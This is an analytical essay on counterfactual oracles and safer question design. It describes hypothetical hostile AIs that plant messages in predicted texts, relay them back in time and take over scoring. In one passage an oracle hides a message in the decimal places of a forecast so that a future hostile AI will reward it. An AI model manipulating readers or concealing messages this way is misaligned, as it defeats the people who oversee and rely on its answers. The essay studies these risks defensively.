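Suppose people ask the oracle for one issue of a business newspaper from next month. In the world where nobody reads the answer, a swindler plants a glowing report about a worthless mining company in that issue, and the editors retract it three days later. The oracle reproduces the report word for word, without the retraction, because it predicts only that issue. Its readers then receive a text that the swindler wrote to deceive people, even though the oracle has no motive to deceive anyone.

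A more capable author could do much more damage. If a hostile AI writes the text in the unread world, an accurate oracle delivers the AI's words to people in the read world, where that AI may not exist yet.

### A message from next week

In *Contest*, the commenter cousin_it proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict a message from the future. People commit in advance that, if the oracle's answer is erased, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past selves. The oracle predicts that message, which could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the location of a disaster. The writers choose the contents after seeing what mattered, so nobody has to think of the right question beforehand.

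cousin_it warned in the same comment that a hostile AI might get hold of such messages. If it takes over during the week, it can write the message itself, and people in the read world get a text designed to make them build or release that AI sooner. Chris Leong, another commenter, had the same worry about Wei Dai's plan to predict forum posts. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum inside a research team instead. That shortens the list of likely authors, though an AI that had taken over could write there too.

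Another of Wei Dai's entries has the oracle predict which actions a committee would recommend, and then carries them out. He noted that this would be faster than cousin_it's scheme, which leaves the decision to a human reader. That reader is the last person who can refuse to act on the predicted text if its author is hostile.

The effect of a small chance of a hostile author depends on how the oracle's answer is scored. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI writes the message, and it would always write the same one. Otherwise, people write one of 1,000 equally likely messages. If only an exact match earns a reward, the oracle gives the AI's message, because that has a 1% chance of being right and each human message has a 0.099% chance. A hostile AI trying to get its message into a world where people read the answer therefore has a reason to be predictable.

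Giving partial credit for similar messages changes the result. If any two human messages are half alike and the AI's message resembles none of them, a human message is expected to score about 0.5 and the AI's 0.01. A system that draws its answer at random from the possible messages would deliver the AI's message 1% of the time.

### Messages relayed from further ahead

People could also pass messages back over longer periods, with each week's message including whatever arrived from the week after. cousin_it called this a "bucket brigade" and thought it a bad idea. A relay can also form by accident, because an erasure hides only one answer. People in the unread world keep consulting oracles, so they may read a hostile message from further ahead:

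1. A hostile AI takes over in week 10 and writes the message meant for people in week 9.
2. The oracle predicts it, and people in week 9 read the prediction and build the AI a week early.
3. The AI now exists in time to write the message meant for week 8, and so on back to the present.

Suppose a hostile AI has a 1% chance of arising in any month, always writes a message, and always persuades its readers. A single one-month prediction then has a 1% chance of carrying a hostile message. A relay reaching back from a year ahead has an 11% chance, and one from ten years ahead has a 70% chance.

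cousin_it concluded that high-bandwidth oracles, which can give long answers, are dangerous and that people shouldn't use them, whether they are counterfactual or not. The danger grows if research on safe AI comes to depend on oracles. That research would go worse in a world where the oracles fall silent, which is the world the predictions describe. Armstrong awarded cousin_it $150 for finding the flaw, as he announced in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*

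cousin_it did consider a precaution: people could use only short-range oracles, and never use one during the period that another oracle is predicting. This would require worldwide coordination. It also protects only the past, since the safety of an answer read today depends on whether people keep to the rule during the period it covers. They would be tempted to break it, because longer or overlapping predictions would give them more power.

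### Pausing after an erasure

Under a simpler rule that emerged later in the *Contest* discussion, people stop using all oracles for N days whenever an oracle that predicts N days ahead has an erasure. Nobody in the unread world then reads a message from further in the future, so there is nothing to relay. Otherwise, people can use oracles as often as they like. If they ask a seven-day oracle one question a week and one answer in 100 is erased, they lose about one week in 100, and erasure insurance could compensate their clients.

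The rule doesn't stop a hostile AI from jumping back once. If one arises within the N days without help from an oracle, it can still write the message. In the example above, this leaves a 1% risk in a one-month prediction, down from as much as 70% without the pause.

The pause also has to cover other people's oracles. Armstrong considered hiding every answer that any oracle publishes during the period in question, but that would require a complete list of those oracles. He also pointed out that a single gap breaks a chain, because no message can pass back across a date that no prediction period includes. Oracles used before that date are then safe from hostile AIs that arise after it, though not from one that arises earlier.

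### Would a hostile AI bother to write?

Wei Dai replied that the danger depends on how the hostile AI makes decisions. The AI would have to sacrifice something in its own world to gain influence in a world where the erasure never happened. This resembles a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it expects that you would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

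A hostile AI in the unread world is in the position of someone who has seen tails. Let C be what it gives up to write the message, B what it would gain from taking over the read world, and s the chance that the message succeeds. Judged from before the erasure draw, writing is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × s × B > p × C,

where p is the probability of erasure. If p and s are both 0.01, the AI should be willing to give up almost as much as B. If p is one half, it should give up only a hundredth of B. Rare erasures therefore make the message a better bargain for an AI that reasons this way. An AI that considers only what it can still achieve in its own world won't pay anything.

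The condition offers limited reassurance. An AI that has taken over the world could write a short message using almost none of its resources, so even a slight interest in the read world might be enough to motivate it. The condition also doesn't apply to texts with readers in the author's own world. The swindler plants his report to cheat investors there, and an AI might write manipulative forum posts for a similar reason.

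Wei Dai also thought that rejecting all high-bandwidth oracles was "too categorical", because using one might sometimes be the best option. Suppose people face a 5% chance of disaster this month, and an oracle's advice would reduce it to 2% but has a 1% chance of coming from a hostile AI. The total risk if they read the advice is about 3%, so they should read it. cousin_it agreed with both of Wei Dai's points.

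### A hostile AI that rewards the oracle

Armstrong's own analysis of the chain describes a more troubling version, in which the oracle has a motive. If a hostile AI takes over before the machine scores an erased answer, the AI can read the stored answer and make the outcome match. It does so only for answers that would help it take over earlier, so the oracle can raise its score by giving such answers. The oracle needs no goal beyond its score, though this version still requires an AI that cares about another world.

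In the earlier example, a company will earn 4 or 8 million, and the honest forecast of 6 has an expected score of −4. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI takes over before scoring. If the forecast hides a useful message in its decimal places, the AI sets the profit to match it exactly. Hiding the message moves the forecast by less than 0.01, so the expected score becomes about 0.99 × −4 = −3.96, and the oracle includes the message. If people accept only whole millions, the oracle can't hide a message in the decimal places. The closest alternatives, 5 and 7, would score −4.95 even with the AI's help.

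This case breaks the assumption that nothing reads an erased answer and acts on it. Armstrong suggests adding a system that shuts the oracle down without a reward if a takeover seems imminent. The hostile AI would then have to seize a shutdown system that people had designed for a different machine, and do so before the prediction period ended. He calls the problem hard and offers no clean solution. He argued that a chain can only speed the arrival of a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway, but later added that cooperating oracles could produce one directly.

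### Messages without an original author

Two oracles might produce a hostile message even if neither has a motive and no hostile AI would have arisen without them. One participant in the discussions imagines an oracle that forecasts share prices and another that forecasts crop yields, where both sets of numbers happen to encode the same hostile AI. If the first answer is erased, people still read the second and run the AI, which then manipulates share prices so that they encode its program. This makes the first forecast accurate. If the second answer is erased instead, the AI encoded in the first makes the second accurate in the same way. An ordinary pair of forecasts would also be accurate, and nobody knows how likely the oracles are to arrive at the pair that encodes the AI. Erasing both answers together prevents each from making the other accurate.

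A loop can also form when a person writes the predicted text. Another entry in *Contest* proposed using an oracle to break difficult questions into easier ones. After an erasure, a person answers the main question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and a machine compares the person's answer with the oracle's. One commenter noticed that the oracle could answer every question with a convincing argument for repeating that argument. The person would read it in reply to a smaller question and copy it as the answer to the main question, making the oracle's prediction perfect.

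Christiano doubted that asking the smaller questions creates a new incentive, since an oracle whose objective covers only the current question can't gain by influencing the others. But if the self-copying argument already appears in the smaller answers, it becomes the accurate prediction for the main answer. Hiding all the smaller answers as well would prevent this, but then people would have to answer every question themselves. With ten smaller questions for each question and four levels below the main question, that would be 11,111 questions.

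### Learning from messages without reading them

Another contest entry assumes that some predicted messages will be hostile and proposes a way to limit their effects. People ask the oracle for a probability distribution over messages and have a computer draw, say, 100 samples, which nobody reads. A program computes something from the whole list, such as the number of messages that sound panicked, and adds random noise before people see the result.

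The noise follows a method called differential privacy, which statisticians use to publish results from medical records without exposing individual patients. In the proposal, changing any one message may multiply the probability of each possible result only by a factor between 0.99 and 1.01. If ten of the 100 messages are hostile, their combined effect lies between

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 and 1.01¹⁰ ≈ 1.10.

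The bound holds even if the hostile authors cooperate and know exactly how the program works. They can make a result at most about 10% more or less likely.

This rule prevents people from reading any message in full. If the program printed one of the 100 samples at random, replacing one message with a hostile text could raise that text's chance of appearing from zero to 1%, which the rule forbids. Even a text that filled all 100 places could be at most 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as likely to appear as if it were absent from the list. There are so many possible texts of the same length that the program would almost certainly print gibberish.

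The noise also makes simpler results less accurate. With a 1% limit per message, a count from the list of 100 has a typical error of about 142, which is larger than the list. If people let the ten hostile messages together double the probability of a result, the typical error falls to about 20. They could then tell a list with 90 panicked messages from a list with 5, but could learn little else from the count.

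Another participant objected that the method would rule out many of the most useful questions, including all of their own entries. The proposer suggested calculating a trading strategy that stays profitable even if some predicted prices are fake. But traders who assume fewer fakes can add less noise and earn more, so competition would reward the traders who take the danger least seriously.

A yes-or-no question can limit hostile influence without added noise. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a hostile AI, and people ask only whether a line of research has more than a 20% chance of succeeding. A hostile AI can move that probability by at most one percentage point, so it can change the answer only when the true figure is close to 20%. It still gets some influence over what people do next, and repeated questions give it more.

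### When a hostile party controls the score

A question that asks for a number can also be vulnerable, because somebody has to record the outcome. Wei Dai lists this problem as reward takeover in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The oracle gives the answer that a hostile AI or an unfriendly government will reward.

Suppose doctors ask which dose of a new drug a trial will find best. The honest expectation is 10 milligrams, but there is a 2% chance that a hostile group will control the trial's database when the machine reads it and enter 1,000. Under squared error, the oracle's best answer is

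0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 = 29.8 milligrams,

almost three times the right dose. If the machine treats any recorded value above 20 as 20, the best answer falls to 10.2. A limit of this kind helps only when people know in advance which values are plausible.

A government that already exists can commit itself, before the erasure draw, to falsifying the record if an erasure happens, so it doesn't have to solve anything like counterfactual mugging. If erasures happen one time in 100, it would rarely have to carry out the plan, but the plan would influence every answer people read.

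In *Contest*, cousin_it noted that low-bandwidth oracles have a milder version of the problem. Suppose judges later reward such an oracle according to how well its chosen plan worked. If one plan on its list would stop a hostile AI that is about to arise, and that AI would give the oracle the highest possible reward, the oracle recommends a different plan.

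## Writing a safer question, and what no wording can fix

A question to a counterfactual oracle has to specify much more than its subject. In *Contest*, Armstrong's sample entry is a question about Google's share price in a month's time. After an erasure, a machine penalizes the oracle by the squared difference between its forecast and the actual price, and for that month the programmers don't put the question to this oracle or any other. The entry specifies the quantity, the scoring, the time span and people's behavior after an erasure, but not who may read the forecast or what readers may do with it.

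### Six decisions to make before asking

The question writer can take these steps in order. Each reduces some of the harms, and each has a cost.

1. State exactly what people will do after an erasure. The oracle predicts the results of that behavior, so writing it down shows which precautions a low forecast depends on, and false reassurance becomes easier to spot. The price is a real commitment. If the plan is to test a drug on 200 patients, people must really run the trial when an erasure comes up.
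2. Ask for a number, or for a choice from a list that people have vetted, unless only free text will do. This removes dangerous instructions and disturbing prose, and it leaves a hostile author very little room. Numbers need rounding: a whole number from 0 to 100 carries less than seven bits, but with ten decimal places it carries about 40. What people give up is the explanation. An engineer may learn that a bridge has a 30% chance of failing without learning which part is weak.
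3. Prefer quantities that readers can't move, such as the strength of an earthquake rather than the number of people it kills. The forecast is then as good for readers as for the unread world, and acting on it can't make it come true. Unfortunately, people mostly want forecasts of things they can change.
4. Keep the time span short. A hostile AI then has less time to arise before the scoring, and readers get new ideas only slightly before the world would have had them anyway. Short forecasts are less useful, though, and they leave less time to notice a danger. If a hidden flaw has a 5% chance of coming to light each month, people have a 46% chance of finding it within a year but only a 5% chance within a month.
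5. Forbid repeat questions during that span. After an erasure, reading a second answer would spoil the unread world, and even without one, repeated questions can drift towards a fixed point. The ban has to cover paraphrases and other oracles. Rubi and Johannes expect operators who want an answer to ask again in different words, and they warn that answers to related questions can leak information about the hidden one. The cost is waiting.
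6. Decide beforehand who will read the answer and what they may do with it. A small group is less likely to include a saboteur or start a panic. Deciding afterwards is harder, because somebody has to read the answer first and may find it too alarming to keep quiet. The people left out lose whatever good the answer would have done them.

The ban requires more waiting when questions look further ahead. Suppose a laboratory asks one question a week, each question looks a year ahead, and erasures hide one answer in 100. The pause rule against relayed messages requires the laboratory to stop using oracles for a year after each erasure. It therefore works for about 100 weeks and then waits for 52, so it spends a third of its time without an oracle. If its questions looked only one week ahead, it would spend about 1% of its time without one.

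A program can sometimes read the answer instead of a person. Several *Contest* entries ask for mathematical proofs, which a proof checker can verify. If people only need to know that a theorem is true, the checker can report this and delete the proof. Mathematicians would lose the ideas in the proof, but nobody would have to read a long text from the oracle.

Another entry combines a one-bit answer with an event that readers can't influence. People ask whether an earthquake of a given size will strike a given area by a given date, and they choose c, the probability above which they would want to act. The oracle earns nothing for "no". For "yes" it earns 1/c − 1 if the earthquake comes and −1 if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected reward for "yes" is

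q × (1/c − 1) − (1 − q) = q/c − 1,

which is positive exactly when q is greater than c. With c at 0.2, a correct "yes" earns 4 and a wrong one costs 1. The entrant proposed this for a low-bandwidth oracle, but a machine can apply the same rule after an erasure. Readers learn only whether the risk is above 20%, which is all they need if they have already decided what to do in each case.

### From a report to a choice among 64 projects

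A lab that wants to know what to work on could ask the oracle to write the report that the lab would publish in a year. Even at one bit per word, a 10,000-word report carries 10,000 bits, which is plenty for a complete recipe or a hostile author's argument.

Instead, the staff write 64 short proposals, number them, and ask which project would do best. Since 64 is 2⁶, the answer carries at most six bits of information. All the technical detail comes from the proposals, which the staff can read before they consult the oracle.

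A single funded project is hard to score because there is nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest that users of a low-bandwidth oracle fund both the project it recommends and a randomly chosen one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does. *Contest* adapts this to the counterfactual oracle. After an erasure, the laboratory draws two projects at random, funds both for a year and judges which did better. The oracle must name the project that would most consistently beat the others.

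One way to score this is to pay the oracle 1 if the project it named is among the two and wins, and 0 otherwise. Let w be the chance that the named project beats a randomly drawn rival. The laboratory draws the named project with probability 2/64, so the expected reward is

p × (1/32) × w,

where p is the probability of erasure. The draw scales every answer's reward equally, just as p does, so the oracle does best by naming the project with the highest w. One contestant proposed a similar conversion for any question with a list of answers, but with a reward of minus infinity whenever the random draw misses the oracle's choice. Every answer would then have an expected reward of minus infinity, and the oracle would have no reason to prefer the best one. A reward of zero for a miss avoids this.

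The random draw is cheap on average. If each project costs $500,000, an erasure costs $1 million, which averages $10,000 per question when one question in 100 leads to an erasure. A low-bandwidth oracle would need a $500,000 comparison project every time. The counterfactual version also makes fair judging easier, because after an erasure nobody knows which project the oracle named, so the judges can't favor it. With a low-bandwidth oracle, people might work harder on the recommended project or judge it more kindly. Another contestant tried to solve this problem by hiding the oracle's rankings until the experiments were over.

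However, the pairwise comparison ignores how much better one project is than another. Suppose a panel would certainly give one project 60 points out of 100, while a second has a 30% chance of 100 points and a 70% chance of 50. The first project wins 70% of the time, although the second has the higher average, at 65. Feedback is also rare, since the laboratory tests the named project in only one question out of 3,200, or about once in 60 years at one question a week.

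The laboratory can fix both problems by having the oracle forecast a panel score for each of the 64 projects. After an erasure, it funds one project at random and scores only the forecast for that project. Any project might be picked, so the oracle has to forecast all of them honestly. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) finds that forecasters have reason to be truthful if they trust that every option has some chance of selection, and that always choosing the option with the best forecast can spoil this incentive. The 64 forecasts together carry about 426 bits if each is a whole number from 0 to 100, but a program can read them, print the number of the top project and delete the rest, so that people still receive only six bits.

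The oracle now learns something from each erasure, but at one question a week it still learns from only one project every two years, so it would need training on past projects first.

### Does naming a project change which one is best?

Like the forecasts for the 26 companies, the choice among 64 projects may or may not be top answer preserving. Armstrong and O'Rourke define the condition exactly for a low-bandwidth oracle. Let L be the list of allowed answers, including a blank answer ∅, and let R(o′) be the reward for answer o′. The condition holds if

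argmax E[R(o′) | o = ∅] = argmax E[R(o′)],

where argmax picks the answer o′ in L with the highest expected reward. On the left, the oracle has said nothing. On the right, it has given an answer and people have read it. If the same answer comes first on both sides, a low-bandwidth oracle and a counterfactual oracle give the same advice.

Suppose project 17 would score 70 if nobody read an answer, project 42 would score 68, and the rest are far behind. The table shows what each would score if the oracle named it and the laboratory funded it:

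| What happens when people hear the answer | Project 17 | Project 42 | Condition holds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing changes | 70 | 68 | Yes |
| Staff work harder on the named project | 75 | 73 | Yes |
| Donors support project 42 if the oracle names it | 70 | 78 | No |
| A rival copies project 17 if the oracle names it | 60 | 68 | No |

A counterfactual oracle names project 17 in all four cases. When donors would have supported project 42, the laboratory gets 70 points but could have had 78. When a rival copies project 17, the laboratory gets 60 points but could have had 68. The answer is equally poor advice in both cases, since the laboratory misses out on 8 points each time, but only the rival leaves it with less than it expected.

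The laboratory doesn't need to predict these reactions precisely. If being named can raise or lower a project's score by at most d points, the leader stays in front whenever its lead is more than 2d. Here the lead is two points, so a reaction of more than one point might change the order. The laboratory could show the answer only to the person who allocates the money. Donors and rivals would then not hear that an oracle had picked a project, although they might work it out from the budget.

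The original question about the report does much worse. People who read a predicted report can start from its results, so they would write a different one, and there is no short list for checking whether the best answer has changed.

Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are those where merely giving an answer can make an unlikely outcome likely. The choice among 64 projects has a little of this problem, since the project that gets the money is the most likely to succeed. The random draw removes most of this effect from the forecast, because every forecast assumes its project is funded.

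### When one of the projects is dangerous

A short list of allowed answers restricts what the oracle can say, but an option on the list can be as harmful as people make it, since even a one-bit answer can recommend launching a missile.

Suppose project 37 is a new process for making fertilizer that would score 90, while the next best project would score 70. Nobody at the laboratory has noticed that the same process makes a powerful explosive. The oracle names project 37, and the laboratory develops it. The answer contains no dangerous text, but it led the laboratory to the one dangerous project among 64. A laboratory that chose at random would have had a 1-in-64 chance of picking it.

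As a precaution, the laboratory should strike out every project on the list that it would refuse to fund, because after an erasure it may have to fund any of the 64, chosen at random.

The question can also tell the panel to give a project zero if it learns within the year that the project is dangerous. This penalty depends only on events in the world where nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect it. Subtracting the harm that follows a reading would instead give the oracle a reason to influence readers. If the panel has a probability d of discovering the danger, project 37's expected score is 90 × (1 − d). The oracle recommends another project if this score falls below 70, which happens when d is greater than about 22%.

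A harsher penalty works even when discovery is less likely. If the panel gives −1,000 points to a dangerous project, the expected score is 90 × (1 − d) − 1,000 × d, where d is the chance of discovery, and a 2% chance puts project 37 behind its rival. But the oracle will also avoid a harmless project that the panel might wrongly condemn. With a 3% chance of a false alarm, a harmless project worth 90 points has an expected score of about 57.

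The penalty has no effect if the panel couldn't recognize the danger within a year. Among dangerous projects, the ranking therefore favors those whose dangers are hard to see, much as predicting published designs favors inventors who missed a danger.

People can use a similar question to look for dangers. *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* describes one of the two entries that shared the low-bandwidth prize, in which the oracle criticizes a plan by choosing from a list of objections. People spend a fixed time thinking about the chosen objection and a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. For a counterfactual oracle, they would examine randomly chosen objections after an erasure. The laboratory could ask which of 64 objections to project 37 would be most worth investigating, but the answer would help only if "could this make an explosive?" were on the list.

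The list does limit a hostile party's influence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that, after an erasure, an attacker takes control of the panel and gives one harmful project 100 points and every other project zero. If an honest panel would give the harmful project 60 points, its expected score rises to 60.8, while the leader's falls from 70 to 68.6. The attack changes the answer only if the harmful project was already within about two points of the leader. If the answer were a predicted report instead, it would in rare cases be the attacker's report, and the attacker could have written every word of it.

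### An alert that arrives when people would want it

The laboratory may care less about picking the best project than about knowing when to stop one. It could use the delayed alert that one contestant proposed in *Contest*, which keeps an erasure secret until the end of the episode. If the oracle chose time t and, after an erasure, the researchers enter t\* as the time when they wish the alert had come, the reward is

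−(t\* − t)²

if the oracle also chose the right message, and minus infinity if it chose the wrong one. With a single possible message, such as "stop and review", no choice of message is necessary.

Squared error is a poor choice for an alarm because it rewards the oracle for giving the average of the possible times. Suppose a research program lasts 12 months, with a 40% chance that it turns dangerous and the researchers wish they had stopped in month 3. Otherwise they record month 12, when the program ends anyway. The best-scoring answer is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.4 months, so if the program is dangerous, the alert comes more than five months late.

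A different scoring rule would help. If the machine deducts nine points for every month the alert is late and one point for every month it is early, the oracle scores highest by sending the alert in month 3 whenever the chance of danger is above 10%. In this example, 60% of those alerts would be false alarms, which may be acceptable if a review takes only a week.

The contestant suggested letting the oracle watch the program and send the alert at any time, instead of fixing the time on the first day, so that it can use early results. The contestant also suggested that the researchers enter a default at the start, which stands unless they change it. If the default is "we wish we had received the alert on the first day" and a disaster prevents them from changing it, the oracle will predict the default, and people in the read world will get an immediate warning. This catches disasters that disable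 the researchers, as long as the scoring machine survives.

Even an alert with only one possible message can convey information through its timing. If the machine can send it at any second of the year, the oracle can convey about 25 bits by choosing when, compared with fewer than six if the machine can send it only at a set time each week. A weekly schedule is usually precise enough.

The same contestant would use a delayed alert to tell investors when their own trades have made a series of predicted share prices too inaccurate to use. This deals with readers' reactions without anyone having to calculate them beforehand. But the people who enter the time must still be able to tell that the predictions have gone wrong.

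### Erasures that exist only in the oracle's model

Real erasures are inconvenient because people lose an answer and may have to fund a random project. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that avoids them. The oracle learns a model of the world from real observations. In a second model, called the planning world, people see a blank screen whatever the oracle does. The oracle works out which answer would best predict events in the planning world, then displays that answer on a real screen for people to read.

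This makes every answer available and gives the oracle no credit for influencing its readers. But the oracle must predict how people behave in front of a blank screen without ever having seen them do so. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's design, random erasures provide those observations. Holtman compares these erasures to exploration, in which a learning system tries unusual actions to find out what they do.

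Holtman suggests that the oracle learn from occasions when people received an answer to a different question, since those people knew no more about the current question than someone with a blank screen. For a flood forecast, it could use weeks in which the river authority asked only about electricity prices. But staff who asked about electricity weren't left waiting for a flood forecast, so they had no reason to put up every barrier as a precaution. The oracle might therefore predict an ordinary week instead of an unusually careful one. This would be a less accurate prediction of what happens after an erasure, but it might be more useful to the people who read it.

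In the choice among 64 projects, Holtman's version loses a way to test the oracle's forecasts. The laboratory promises to fund random projects after an erasure, but that promise has no effect if no erasure ever happens. The oracle's records then contain only projects that somebody chose to fund, and nobody tests its forecasts for the rest. If engineers can read and edit the oracle's model, they could write the random draw into the planning world, as Holtman describes for other systems. But the engineers still couldn't check whether the oracle had predicted the results of that draw correctly.

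Holtman's oracle also has no more reason to avoid harm than the original, since its reward measures only how well the answer predicts what happens when the screen stays blank.

### Choosing a different unread world

Rubi and Johannes compare the question "What would happen if nobody read this answer?" with several other counterfactuals. If people ask what would happen if this oracle didn't exist, the oracle may predict that somebody would build another one and ask it the same thing. Asking what would happen if no oracle could exist removes the second oracle but describes a world very unlike ours. That world might still produce good research on AI safety, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying the release of powerful AI. Nobody knows how to train an oracle on this question either, since no real episode takes place in such a world.

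A commenter on their post proposed a world where oracles exist but nobody can ever read their predictions. People there would have no reason to build a second oracle, and the world would otherwise look more like ours. Laboratories could approximate this world by erasing all oracles' answers together, if they were willing to coordinate.

Rubi and Johannes also consider replacing the oracle with a much simpler one that gives a fixed set of probabilities. People could then publish the simple forecast after each erasure, so nobody would be left waiting for an answer. But the choice of replacement can determine whether the oracle's forecast causes harm. Customers of the rumor-hit bank withdraw 5% of deposits if they read a forecast below 25%, and 90% if they read a higher one. With a replacement fixed at 20%, the oracle correctly predicts withdrawals of 5%, and publishing that forecast keeps customers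 calm. With a replacement fixed at 30%, the oracle predicts 90%, and publishing that starts a run. The question writer has to know where the tipping point is to choose safely, and a writer who knew that could have avoided the run in other ways.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, rejects asking about a world where nobody reads the answer. Anyone who reads the answer knows that this premise is false, so if the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig proposes that the oracle instead report a range of values that stays correct however readers narrow it down. A fixed rule selects the smallest suitable range, so the oracle has no choice to exploit. For simple questions about probabilities, and under a mild assumption about reactions, the range runs from the value without any information to the value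 that repeated questioning would reach.

A range is a better answer for readers who want to know how much their reactions could change the outcome. It doesn't make the outcome less harmful, since a range from 30% to 90% would frighten the bank's customers too. It also requires an oracle that predicts its own influence, and Heitzig notes that ranges are hard to elicit with proper scoring rules. An erased episode couldn't be used to score the range either, because the range describes what happens after people read it.

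### What the wording leaves unsolved

Every precaution so far requires either the question writer to foresee the danger when vetting the list or people in the unread world to recognize it before the scoring. A careful writer and a one-year panel would both miss an explosive that takes three years to discover. A longer episode gives the panel more time, but it also gives hostile authors more time and delays the laboratory's feedback.

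Harmless answers can also combine into a harmful whole. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, people trust only five-bit messages but want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. If they ask two low-bandwidth oracles for five bits each, the oracles might each supply half of a dangerous message. L × L, the set of all pairs from a list L, can be unsafe even when L is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose that people check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

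A counterfactual oracle has no motive to assemble such a message, but its answers can still combine harmfully by accident. Suppose the laboratory asks for the best of 64 ingredients, then the best of 64 catalysts, then the best of 64 temperatures. Its staff vet all 192 items and find nothing wrong. Together, the three answers select one of 262,144 recipes, most of which nobody has considered. Checking each answer for accuracy wouldn't reveal that the recipe makes an explosive, so someone has to examine the whole recipe before anybody uses it.

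The wording can't control what readers do with the answer either. A question may state that only the finance director will see the answer, but the oracle has no way to enforce this. The director may tell a friend, or a new director may use last year's ranking to decide which projects to cancel. Only controls outside the question, such as access rules and a person with the authority to withhold an answer, can deal with this.

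Some researchers would add a second AI as a check. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes that people ask about a world in which the answer is immediately deleted, then run a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the answer might cause harm. The second copy doesn't change the first one's prediction, so the first has no incentive to persuade it. Bengio and colleagues likewise define a dangerous predictor by the harm it would cause when deployed behind a separate guardrail. Such a check can catch dangers that the question writer missed. But it has to predict what happens when people read the answer, and erased episodes contain no examples of that. To test a verdict of "harmful", somebody would have to release the answer and see whether it caused harm.

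The table matches each harm with the change that helps most and with the part of the danger that remains.

| Harm | Change that helps | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody misuses dangerous details | Replace free text with a number or a vetted choice | The choice can still show an attacker where to look |
| The answer recommends something with a hidden danger | Give a very low score to anything that proves dangerous after an erasure | Dangers that nobody recognizes before the scoring |
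| The text distresses or disturbs its readers | Ask for the bare fact, and let people decide beforehand whether to hear it | A single date or diagnosis can distress someone |
| Readers relax because the forecast is low | Write down the precautions people take after an erasure, or ask about something readers can't move | Readers may drop a precaution that nobody listed |
| A disaster prevents the scoring | Set a default that counts as a warning if nobody changes it | Disasters that also destroy the scoring machine |
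| Acting on the answer brings about a bad outcome | Forbid repeat questions and limit who hears the answer | One reading can be enough to start a run |
| A hostile party writes the text or controls the score | Use a short list and a short time span, and pause after an erasure | Influence over close choices, and harmful options already on the list |
| Harmless answers combine into something dangerous | Ask fewer related questions, and examine the combination before using it | Combinations whose danger nobody recognizes |
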